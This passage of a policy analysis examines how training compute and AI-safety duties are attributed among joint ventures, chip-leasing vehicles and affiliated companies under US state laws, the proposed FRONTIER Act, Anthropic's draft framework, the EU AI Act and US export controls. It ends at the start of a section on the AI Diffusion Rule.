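Shareholding is no better as a basis for counting compute. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January, and Nvidia is buying a $1.5 billion stake. Dividing the Ohio compute among SB Energy's shareholders would give some to Nvidia and presumably most of the rest to SoftBank. OpenAI would get only a small part, even though it has a 20-year lease on the campus.

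### Companies that exist to hold chips

Hyperion's venture probably leaves Meta to buy the chips, but some special-purpose vehicles buy chips themselves. In June 2026, one named Compute SPV arranged to buy about 1 GW of TPUs, roughly a million chips, and lease them to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* explains that Anthropic had no credit rating and couldn't borrow enough to buy them, while Google and Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, didn't want to keep them on their books.

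Almost all the money is debt. Investors bought $34.5 billion of notes, and Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, put in $800 million of equity. 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, says this in effect makes Atlas SP the vehicle's owner. If Anthropic stops paying rent, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall on the safest $30 billion of notes.

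Only the user rule would assign this vehicle's compute to Anthropic. If the chips are Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each counted as about 2.3 H100e, the vehicle will hold 2.3 million H100e, about as much as Meta owned at the end of 2025. Dividing by equity would assign all of it to Atlas SP, even though Atlas SP supplied only about 2% of the money and doesn't develop AI models. The consolidation test could assign it to Atlas SP or Broadcom, depending on which would direct a sale or a new lease if Anthropic defaulted.

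The count also depends on the date. The lenders hand over the money in stages, as The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* notes, so the vehicle may not have bought all its chips yet. An analyst who added 2.3 million H100e to Anthropic's total on the day the deal closed would have counted chips that Anthropic couldn't use. The chips could also be counted twice, once for the vehicle and once for Google, if an estimate based on TPU production assumes that Google keeps every TPU it orders.

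### What emissions rules would do to the count

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the international standard for companies' emissions reports, lets each company choose how to draw its reporting boundary for jointly owned sites. It applies to compute only by analogy, since its rules cover emissions and don't mention chips or training runs.

A company can count a joint venture by equity share, financial control or operational control, the three options in the EPA's guide. Under either kind of control, it counts all of an operation or none of it. A company usually has financial control of the operations it consolidates in its accounts. It has operational control if it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies at the site.

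Suppose Hyperion's first 2 GW held the same mix of chips as Abilene, which has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. The site would have about 2.5 million H100e. Treating all of that as part of the venture gives three very different totals for Meta:

| Approach | Meta's share | Meta's count |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 20% | 0.5 million H100e |
| Financial control | None | 0 |
| Operational control | All | 2.5 million H100e |

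Meta's 20% share under the equity approach comes only from its stake in the venture, because an operating lease wouldn't add to it under the Protocol. The Blue Owl funds would be assigned the other 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the funds used the equity approach and Meta used operational control, together they would report 4.5 million H100e for a site that has 2.5 million.

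The low totals come from treating the chips as part of the building. If Meta buys the chips itself, the venture doesn't own them, and all three approaches count 100% of them as Meta's. A regulator who adopted these rules would need to apply them to the chips, and to ask who owns and uses the chips separately from who owns and uses the building.

Even then, a compute rule could use the wrong meaning of "operational control". For emissions, it makes sense to look for the company that runs the equipment and can make it more efficient. Epoch AI uses the same phrase for the power to move chips from one kind of work to another. At Abilene, Oracle probably has control in the first sense, because it operates the facility as part of its cloud, while OpenAI seems to have it in the second. At Hyperion, Meta will have both, since it will manage the property and choose the work. In Ohio, SB Energy will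 operate the campus and OpenAI will presumably choose the work done there, so a compute rule that copied the Protocol's definition could make a SoftBank energy company responsible for OpenAI's training runs.

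## California, New York and the FRONTIER Act bill: counting a company with its affiliates

California and New York regulate the companies that train large AI models, regardless of who owns the chips or runs the data centre. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both states' laws place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that supply compute. Oracle therefore has no duties under either law for operating OpenAI's chips in Abilene, and C, the cloud company that rents chips to A and B's joint venture, would have none either. Cases in which companies share the training itself are harder.

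California passed SB 53 in September 2025. The amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted a similar law with the same 10^26 threshold in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

### Compute by model, revenue by group

California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define frontier models and frontier developers in almost the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such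 a model or begun to train one.

A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controller, whether directly or through other companies.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's attorney general can seek the main civil penalties only from large frontier developers. These penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

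The laws add up revenue across a corporate group but not compute. Suppose a parent with $50 billion in revenue owns two companies, X and Y, and each trains its own model with 0.9×10^26 FLOP. The group has used 1.8×10^26 FLOP, but neither model passes the threshold, so neither company has any duties. If X had instead trained a single model with 1.1×10^26 FLOP and Y had trained nothing, the group would have used less compute, but X would have the duties of a large frontier developer, even if it earned no money itself.

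This makes sense because the threshold is meant to identify models that might be dangerous, and two models trained with 0.9×10^26 FLOP each are generally less capable than one trained with 1.8×10^26. For the same reason, neither law adds up the separate models of a single company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favors aiming such laws at large developers rather than particular models, and California and New York do some of each.

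Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from escaping the stricter duties by putting its lab in a subsidiary that sells nothing. It makes no difference, for example, whether Alphabet runs Google DeepMind as a division or as a separate company. The rule hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, because each has far more than $500 million in revenue on its own.

Revenue is a poor substitute for compute. A lab funded by investors could train a model with ten times the compute threshold and still not count as large, while a supermarket chain that trained one model just above the threshold would. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), California's legislators initially set the revenue line at $100 million and raised it to address opponents' concerns.

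The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined large developers as those spending at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 40 million H100e-hours at 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. That would cost about $54 million at the price Epoch AI assumed for Meta's rentals in 2025, or $132 million at roughly the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026. The $100 million threshold was therefore close to the cost of one run at the compute threshold.

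### When two companies share a run

A and B's joint venture is clearly a frontier developer. New York's definition of a person expressly includes joint ventures, and California's law surely covers a company that trains a model in its own name. The venture became a frontier developer on the first day of its training run, well before it crossed 10^26 FLOP, because both states' definitions of a frontier developer include a person who "intends to use" that much computing power.

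It is much less clear whether the venture is a *large* frontier developer. It has no revenue, so the answer depends on whether A and B control it and therefore count as its affiliates. Neither law defines control. Under the accounting definition, neither A nor B has control if they must agree on everything. The venture would then be counted without them and would need no safety framework, even if A and B each earned $10 billion a year. Under the merger-review definition, both have control, so their combined $20 billion would count toward the venture's revenue, and it would have all the duties of a large frontier developer.

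New York can settle this by regulation, because RAISE lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the law. This will be harder in California, where legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

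A regulator could also argue that A and B are frontier developers themselves. If A's managers decided to do the training run and its engineers started it, A arguably "initiated the training" and used the venture's chips to do it. A's own revenue would then count, and nobody would have to decide who controls the venture. This argument would be weak against a partner that only provided money.

Suppose instead that A and B never form a company but agree to train one model together, each supplying 0.8×10^26 FLOP from chips it rents separately. The result is a frontier model, because the definition of a frontier model counts all the compute that went into it, whoever supplied it. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to a model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Whether the law covers A and B depends on the interpretation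 of those words.

| Reading | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Each company counts only the compute it supplied | Neither covered | Neither covered |
| Each company counts the whole run it helped to plan | Both covered | Both covered |
| The two companies together are one "person" | Covered as a group | Covered only if "person" includes such a group |

The most natural reading of "the person has used" is probably that each company counts only the compute it supplied. The words "intends to use" don't change this, because A intends to supply only half the run's compute. But a frontier model would then exist with no frontier developer responsible for it, which is absurd.

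There is a decent argument for counting the whole run for each company, because developers routinely use chips that belong to someone else, and A could be said to use B's chips just as it would use a cloud company's. But the whole run should count for a company only if that company helped to plan it. A startup that downloads a free model someone else trained with 3×10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^22 has used a tiny fraction of the total, and the words "the person has used" seem designed to leave that startup out.

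New York's definition of a person offers a better route because it includes any "group of persons acting in concert", which describes A and B well. The group used 1.6×10^26 FLOP to train the model. A's and B's revenues would presumably count as the group's, with no need to show control. The law doesn't specify which member must publish the reports or pay a penalty, so the regulator would have to work that out.

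The definitions section of California's law doesn't define "person". A court would have to rely on the state's general definitions or ordinary usage, and a loose partnership might not qualify as one. A split run is therefore more likely to fall outside California's law than New York's.

New York's group rule combines companies but doesn't add together the compute used to train their separate models. If X and Y acted in concert but trained separate models with 0.9×10^26 FLOP each, the group would still have no frontier model.

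How California's law treats SpaceX and Cursor depends on their corporate form. In the earlier example, each did half the training of a model that took 1.6×10^26 FLOP. If Cursor remains a separate subsidiary after SpaceX's purchase, the affiliate rule adds only its revenue to SpaceX's, and California would still have to decide whether either company had used enough compute for the law to apply. If SpaceX instead absorbed Cursor into the same legal entity as its lab, California would not face that question, because one company would have used all the compute.

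### New York's ownership disclosure

From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the new office. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is, roughly, someone who enjoys the benefits of ownership even if the shares are in another name. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of 50% or more.

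Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. With that stake, it would have to appear in OpenAI's statement while OpenAI remains private, but not once OpenAI lists its shares. The higher threshold for listed companies may exist because federal securities rules already require their large shareholders to report their stakes.

A private subsidiary of a public company fits both rules. Suppose A, a publicly traded company, owns 51% of a venture and B owns 49%. The venture should list both owners because it is privately held, but its ultimate parent is publicly traded, which suggests listing only A. Listing both would be safest.

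The 5% threshold would cover all eleven partners in the earlier example, since each owns about 9%. With 21 equal partners, each would own less than 5%, and none would have to appear.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. The office must also publish a list of the developers that have filed. The law excludes contact details from publication but doesn't clearly require the office to publish the owners' names.

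The disclosure has limited value for counting compute because it reveals a developer's owners but not its suppliers or the ventures in which it holds shares. Anthropic's statement wouldn't include the chips it rents from SpaceX, and Meta's wouldn't include its 20% of the Hyperion venture. Also, only large frontier developers have to file, so a venture that claims to have no affiliates, and therefore no revenue, would also claim that it need not disclose its owners. The office would then have to identify the venture's owners some other way before it could challenge the claim.

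### The FRONTIER Act adds spending

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would replace much of this. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it with five cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, whose definitions largely followed the state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

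The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for each model. It then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development. Both totals include affiliates' amounts and cover the previous 36 months, and the developer recalculates them on the first day of each month.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
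|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on models and incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It also credits the bill with fixing a flaw in the June draft, whose revenue-only thresholds let a well-funded lab with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. The fix is partial, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to count as large. A lab with no revenue would now have to report on its models and incidents, but even if it spent $5 billion, it would not need a safety framework or audit unless its affiliates had revenue.

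Spending tracks compute more closely than revenue does, but still loosely. At the two rental prices above, $1 billion would buy between 7.6×10^26 and 1.9×10^27 FLOP, enough for roughly eight to nineteen training runs at the threshold. A developer could therefore train several frontier models and remain in the bottom tier, although salaries and other development costs would use up some of the money. OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 and 2025 cost roughly $13 billion, enough to meet the top tier's spending test.

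The bill counts money "attributable to artificial intelligence development", along with money spent on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. It doesn't limit this to frontier models, so the cost of training Meta's recommendation systems would presumably count. Inference isn't on the list, so a company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers would have to divide the chips' cost between the two, which is as hard as dividing Google's chips between DeepMind and everything else.

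Buying chips and renting them would also give different results. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", even if the company spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. A company that paid $1.2 billion for chips in January 2027 would meet the spending test immediately. Three years later the purchase would drop out of the total, though the chips might still be running. A company that rented similar chips for $300 million a year would never meet the test on rent alone, because it would pay $900 million in any 36 months.

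Payments inside a group could inflate the total. Suppose a company buys $600 million of chips for AI training and rents them to an affiliated lab for $600 million. Adding the purchase to the rent gives $1.2 billion, although only $600 million has left the group. Consolidated accounts would remove the internal payment, but the bill's definitions don't mention such payments. The state laws also don't mention sales between affiliates.

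### An affiliate only through an intermediary

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a serious mistake. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is controlled by it or under common control with it through that intermediary. Read literally, this excludes the most ordinary case, a parent that owns its lab directly. California and New York include both direct and indirect control.

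| Who is related to the lab | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| A parent that owns the lab directly | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| A parent that owns the lab through a holding company | Affiliate | Affiliate |
| A sister company with the same direct parent | Affiliate | Unclear |

Say a lab spends $700 million on AI development over 36 months and earns nothing. Its parent spends another $600 million and earns $2 billion. Together they are well inside the large tier. But if the parent owns the lab directly, the definition, read literally, counts only the lab's own $700 million and zero revenue. Inserting an empty holding company between them would make the lab a large frontier developer, even though its work and funding had not changed.

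The definition's omission of direct control is almost certainly a drafting error. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the upper tiers as "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct parents. The bill shows other signs of haste, such as references to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered, not lettered. A court might well read the definition to include direct control, but a company facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue otherwise. Congress could fix the problem by adding "directly or".

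The bill's definitions section doesn't define "control" or "entity" either, so the bill has the same difficulty as the state laws with a venture that has two equal owners. Unlike New York's law, it doesn't expressly mention joint ventures or groups.

The FRONTIER Act bill's wording covers split training runs better than the state laws' in one respect. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and omits the state laws' language about how much the person itself has used. If A and B each count as having trained the model, both are covered, even though each supplied only half the compute. But the bill also drops "intends to use", which makes it less clear whether a developer has duties in the early weeks of a run.

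The FRONTIER Act bill copies New York's ownership disclosure requirement, including its 5% and 50% thresholds, but requires yearly renewal and sets a penalty of $10,000 a day. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms made models trained with 5×10^25 FLOP dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law.

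These details matter more because the bill would override closely related state laws. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would replace a broad definition of affiliate with one that may exclude direct parents.

In September 2026 the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. An amendment could easily correct the affiliate definition, so anyone applying the July text should check it against the latest version.

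### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in a framework the company published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

That framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion, so a well-funded lab with no revenue could be covered. Revenue from other businesses, such as a supermarket chain's grocery sales, would not count.

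The draft bill may not use the same thresholds as the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, uses the framework's figures to explain which companies the rules would cover and doesn't quote a definition from the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language but doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law.

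The framework's scope provisions don't mention affiliates, so a company can more easily avoid coverage by splitting into separate entities. The table compares two labs that each train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and have no revenue of their own.

| Lab | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, read literally | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, spends $2 billion a year | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
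| Owned directly by a parent with $50 billion in revenue, spends $500 million a year | Large frontier developer | Basic duties | Not covered |

Anthropic's framework would cover the second lab only if "developer" meant the whole corporate group and the group earned or spent enough on AI. A bill based on the framework could make that meaning of "developer" clear by borrowing the affiliate definition from California or New York.

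## The EU AI Act: deciding who provides a jointly trained model

The EU AI Act places the duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is roughly the company that puts a model on the European market. Unlike the US laws, the Act has no size test that depends on affiliates, so nobody has to decide whether A and B control their joint venture. Who counts as the provider depends on whose name the model carries and, if several companies worked on it, who was working for whom.

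The Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be anywhere in the world and can offer the model for free. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so C, which only rented out machines, isn't a provider.

Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't pose such risks.

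The main guide to these rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Who the provider is

If organisation B develops a model on behalf of organisation A, and A puts it on the market, A is the provider, even if B did all the training. A company that only hosts someone else's model in an online repository doesn't become its provider. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then releases it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but might be the consortium itself. The European Commission would decide each case on its facts.

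The table shows how these rules apply to the model that A and B's venture trained with 1.6×10^26 FLOP, and to the same model trained without a venture.

| Situation | Provider |
|---|---|
| The venture sells the model under its own name | The venture |
| The venture trains the model for A, which sells it under A's name | A |
| A and B form no company, and A coordinates the project | Usually A |
| A and B form no company and have no coordinator | Perhaps the consortium |
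| A and B each sell the model under their own names | A, B or both |
| A and B use the model only for their own research | Probably nobody |

Any provider in the table is responsible for the full 1.6×10^26 FLOP, which is sixteen times the threshold. Splitting ownership of the run doesn't reduce that total, however many partners share it.

If a consortium has no coordinator, the words "other body" in the definition of provider could cover the consortium itself, even if it isn't a company. But the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a body with no assets.

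The Commission's examples don't cover two partners, A and B, who sell the same model. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. If A launched the model in March and B launched the same model in June, B could argue that A had already placed it on the market. This argument would make little difference, because A would be responsible for the model either way.

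The last row is more important. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if the model is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A and B would therefore probably have no duties under these rules if they used a very large model to speed up their own research. California's and New York's laws, by contrast, can apply from the first day of training.

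The choice of provider could also change the maximum fine, which is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The venture has no revenue, so its maximum would be €15 million if only its own turnover counted. If A were the provider and earned $10 billion a year, the maximum would be $300 million. The guidelines don't specify whether a parent's turnover counts.

### Models inside other companies' products

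When a developer first supplies its model to another company in the EU, the developer is the model's provider. The company that builds a product with the model may be the provider of an "AI system", which is subject to separate rules. OpenAI would therefore remain the provider of a model that Microsoft put inside an office program.

The rules can also make a company the provider of a model it had no part in training. Suppose an American startup trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and licenses it to an American software company on terms that clearly rule out any use in the EU. If the software company sells a product containing the model there anyway, it becomes the model's provider and would have to document a training run for which it may have no records.

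### What counts towards the total

The European Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
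| Training any earlier models that the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Training a "parent" model that teaches this one (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would have left this compute out, and warned against treating developers who make their own data differently from those who buy it. The Commission's rule seems to treat both alike, because it covers private data whoever generated it. But it makes a model's total depend on whether someone has published the data, even though publication doesn't affect what the model can do.

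When models are merged, the Commission adds up their training compute, as Erben and colleagues recommended. If A and B each train a model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP and average the parameters, the merged model counts as having used 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

Distillation, by contrast, can leave a large amount of compute uncounted. A could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it private, and let B use it to teach a smaller model that takes 5×10^24 FLOP to train. B's total would include the compute the parent used to generate private training data, but none of the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent.

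Providers may calculate the total from the hardware (chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation) or from the model's architecture (roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, for language models that use all their parameters at every step). They may also use any other method they judge accurate to within 30%. They must count every operation equally, whatever the number format.

### One partner pre-trains and the other fine-tunes

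Suppose A pre-trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

B then uses the model to generate a trillion tokens of private synthetic data and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 6:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP

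Finally, B fine-tunes the model on 4,000 H100s for 20 days, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

4,000 × 1,728,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 10.7×10^24 FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold, although neither partner used that much compute alone. If B had published the synthetic data, the total for the same model would be 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

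Who counts as the model's provider depends on whether B was working for A. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model, even after release. If A hired B, there is one model, trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and A is its provider.

The Commission takes this broad view because developers keep changing their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It also closes a loophole. If each contractor's work produced a new model with its own count, A could keep every count below 10^25 by hiring enough contractors.

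If B was working for itself, a different rule applies. An outside company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. B's fine-tuning used 38% as much compute as the 7.2×10^24 FLOP A used, so B is the provider of the modified version. B's total includes A's compute because B started from A's model, so B has the systemic-risk duties. A is still the provider of the original model, which is below the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, also notes that both companies may have duties after a large modification.

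It won't always be clear whether B was working for A. The Commission suggests that control of the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be important. If B fine-tuned the model through A's online service and never received the weights, that would be evidence that A modified the model. Here, control of the model matters more than control of the chips or of either company.

The one-third rule is relative because adding the same data to a larger model takes more compute. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold. A modifier's duties on ordinary documentation, copyright and data summaries cover only the modification, so a company that fine-tunes a huge model doesn't have to document all the original training.

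The rule leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose A had used 9×10^24 FLOP and B, working independently, had added 2×10^24. The new model took 1.1×10^25 FLOP, but B added only 22% of A's total, so B isn't a provider under the one-third rule. A's own model is below the threshold, so nobody would have systemic-risk duties for the new model. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. However, the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that B had changed the model significantly.

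For frontier models, the European rules work better than California's. In the earlier example, SpaceX and Cursor each did half the training of a model that took 1.6×10^26 FLOP, and it was unclear whether California's law covered either of them. Under the EU guidelines, one of them is the provider and is responsible for all 1.6×10^26 FLOP. SpaceX is the provider if it released the model and Cursor was working on its behalf. If Cursor was working for itself and released the model under its own name, Cursor is the provider, because it added as much compute as the original training used.

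### Notifying the Commission before training

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model passes 10^25 FLOP or the provider knows that it will. Developers of large models plan their use of chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider calculated it.

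The joint venture's run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its sixth day, but the venture would have to notify the Commission earlier. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically finalise their compute allocation three to four weeks before training. On that schedule, the two-week notification deadline would fall one to two weeks before training began.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute throughout the model's life. If A plans from the start to have B fine-tune the model on its behalf, A should include B's compute in its first estimate, even though A's own training will never reach 10^25 FLOP. If A hires B later, A must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass the threshold.

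The provider can argue in its notification that the model isn't among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider.

The 30% margin makes the threshold hard to enforce for models near it. A provider that honestly estimates 9×10^24 FLOP could actually have used 1.17×10^25 and still be within the margin.

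### When a partner holds the records

A provider may not have its partner's logs, but the Commission accepts approximations if the provider explains them. Suppose A hired B and knows how much synthetic data B generated, but has only a cloud bill for the 1.92 million H100-hours B used for fine-tuning. If utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the fine-tuning took between 1.4×10^24 and 4.1×10^24 FLOP. The model's total is then between 9.4×10^24 and 12.1×10^24 FLOP.

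The midpoint is 10.7×10^24, and both ends are within 13% of it, well inside the 30% margin. A can therefore make an acceptable estimate without knowing B's utilisation, and it should notify the Commission because the midpoint is above the threshold. The estimate is close enough because most of the compute was A's own. If B had done the pre-training, the same uncertainty about utilisation would make the estimate much too rough, and A would need B's parameter and token counts instead. The safest course is to require all these records in a contract signed before training starts.

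The guidelines include a fallback for an independent modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute. The limit is then 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP if it doesn't, instead of a third of the original compute. This is much stricter for large models. A third of the 5×10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4 is about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the fallback limit.

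A modifier therefore has good reason to look for the original compute total, but the provider's standard documentation may not include it. According to a European Commission Q&A, companies building on a model receive information about its architecture, parameters and training data. The Q&A lists computational resources only in the separate documentation for the authorities.

The Commission may also find it hard to get records from anyone but the provider. It can demand documents about general-purpose models from their providers, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' data. Cloud companies can estimate the size of a customer's training run without seeing the model, so C might have the best independent evidence about the venture's run.

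### Company groups

Like the California and New York laws, the Act applies its threshold to the training compute of each model, not to the total for a company or group. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The Act also places the duties on the company whose name is on the model, which may not be the company that made the decisions. If the venture releases the model under its own name, the venture is the provider, even if it has no staff and A's managers ordered the training run. A and B would then have no provider duties, and the Commission would have to deal with a company that has only the information its owners give it.

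### Changes since the guidelines

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set concerned safety, security and monitoring, and that another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about compute totals or joint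 training, so the provider rules for partnerships remain largely untested.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the articles that contain the compute threshold, the duty to notify and the main duties of providers. It added a rule that, with some exceptions, the AI Office supervises an AI system if the system and the model behind it come from the same provider or from providers in the same "undertaking". An undertaking is roughly a single business that may include several companies. If one Alphabet company developed a model and another built a chatbot on it, the AI Office would normally supervise both. The rule only determines who supervises the chatbot, and doesn't combine the companies' compute.

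The Commission doesn't appear to have revised its guidelines. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the threshold above which a model that generates language, images or audio normally counts as general-purpose.

The 10^25 threshold is more likely to change, and the Commission can change it without amending the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had called for one and tens of models were about to exceed the current threshold.

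Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the California and New York laws. The venture's model would still exceed it because the Act counts the whole training run. The fallback limit for companies that modify systemic-risk models would rise tenfold, to 3.3×10^25 FLOP. The gap in the one-third rule would also grow tenfold, so independent modifiers could produce models with up to 1.3×10^26 FLOP without any company having systemic-risk duties for them.

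## US export controls: counting chips by ultimate parent company

US export controls apply earlier than the EU AI Act, when someone ships a chip or, since November 2026, rents out its computing power abroad. They often depend on where the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, has its headquarters. Nvidia chips going to Malaysia can need the same licence as chips going to China if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai.

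The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Since January 2025 it has counted chips by a company's worldwide total, the buyer's ownership, and the share of a data centre that a customer rents.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

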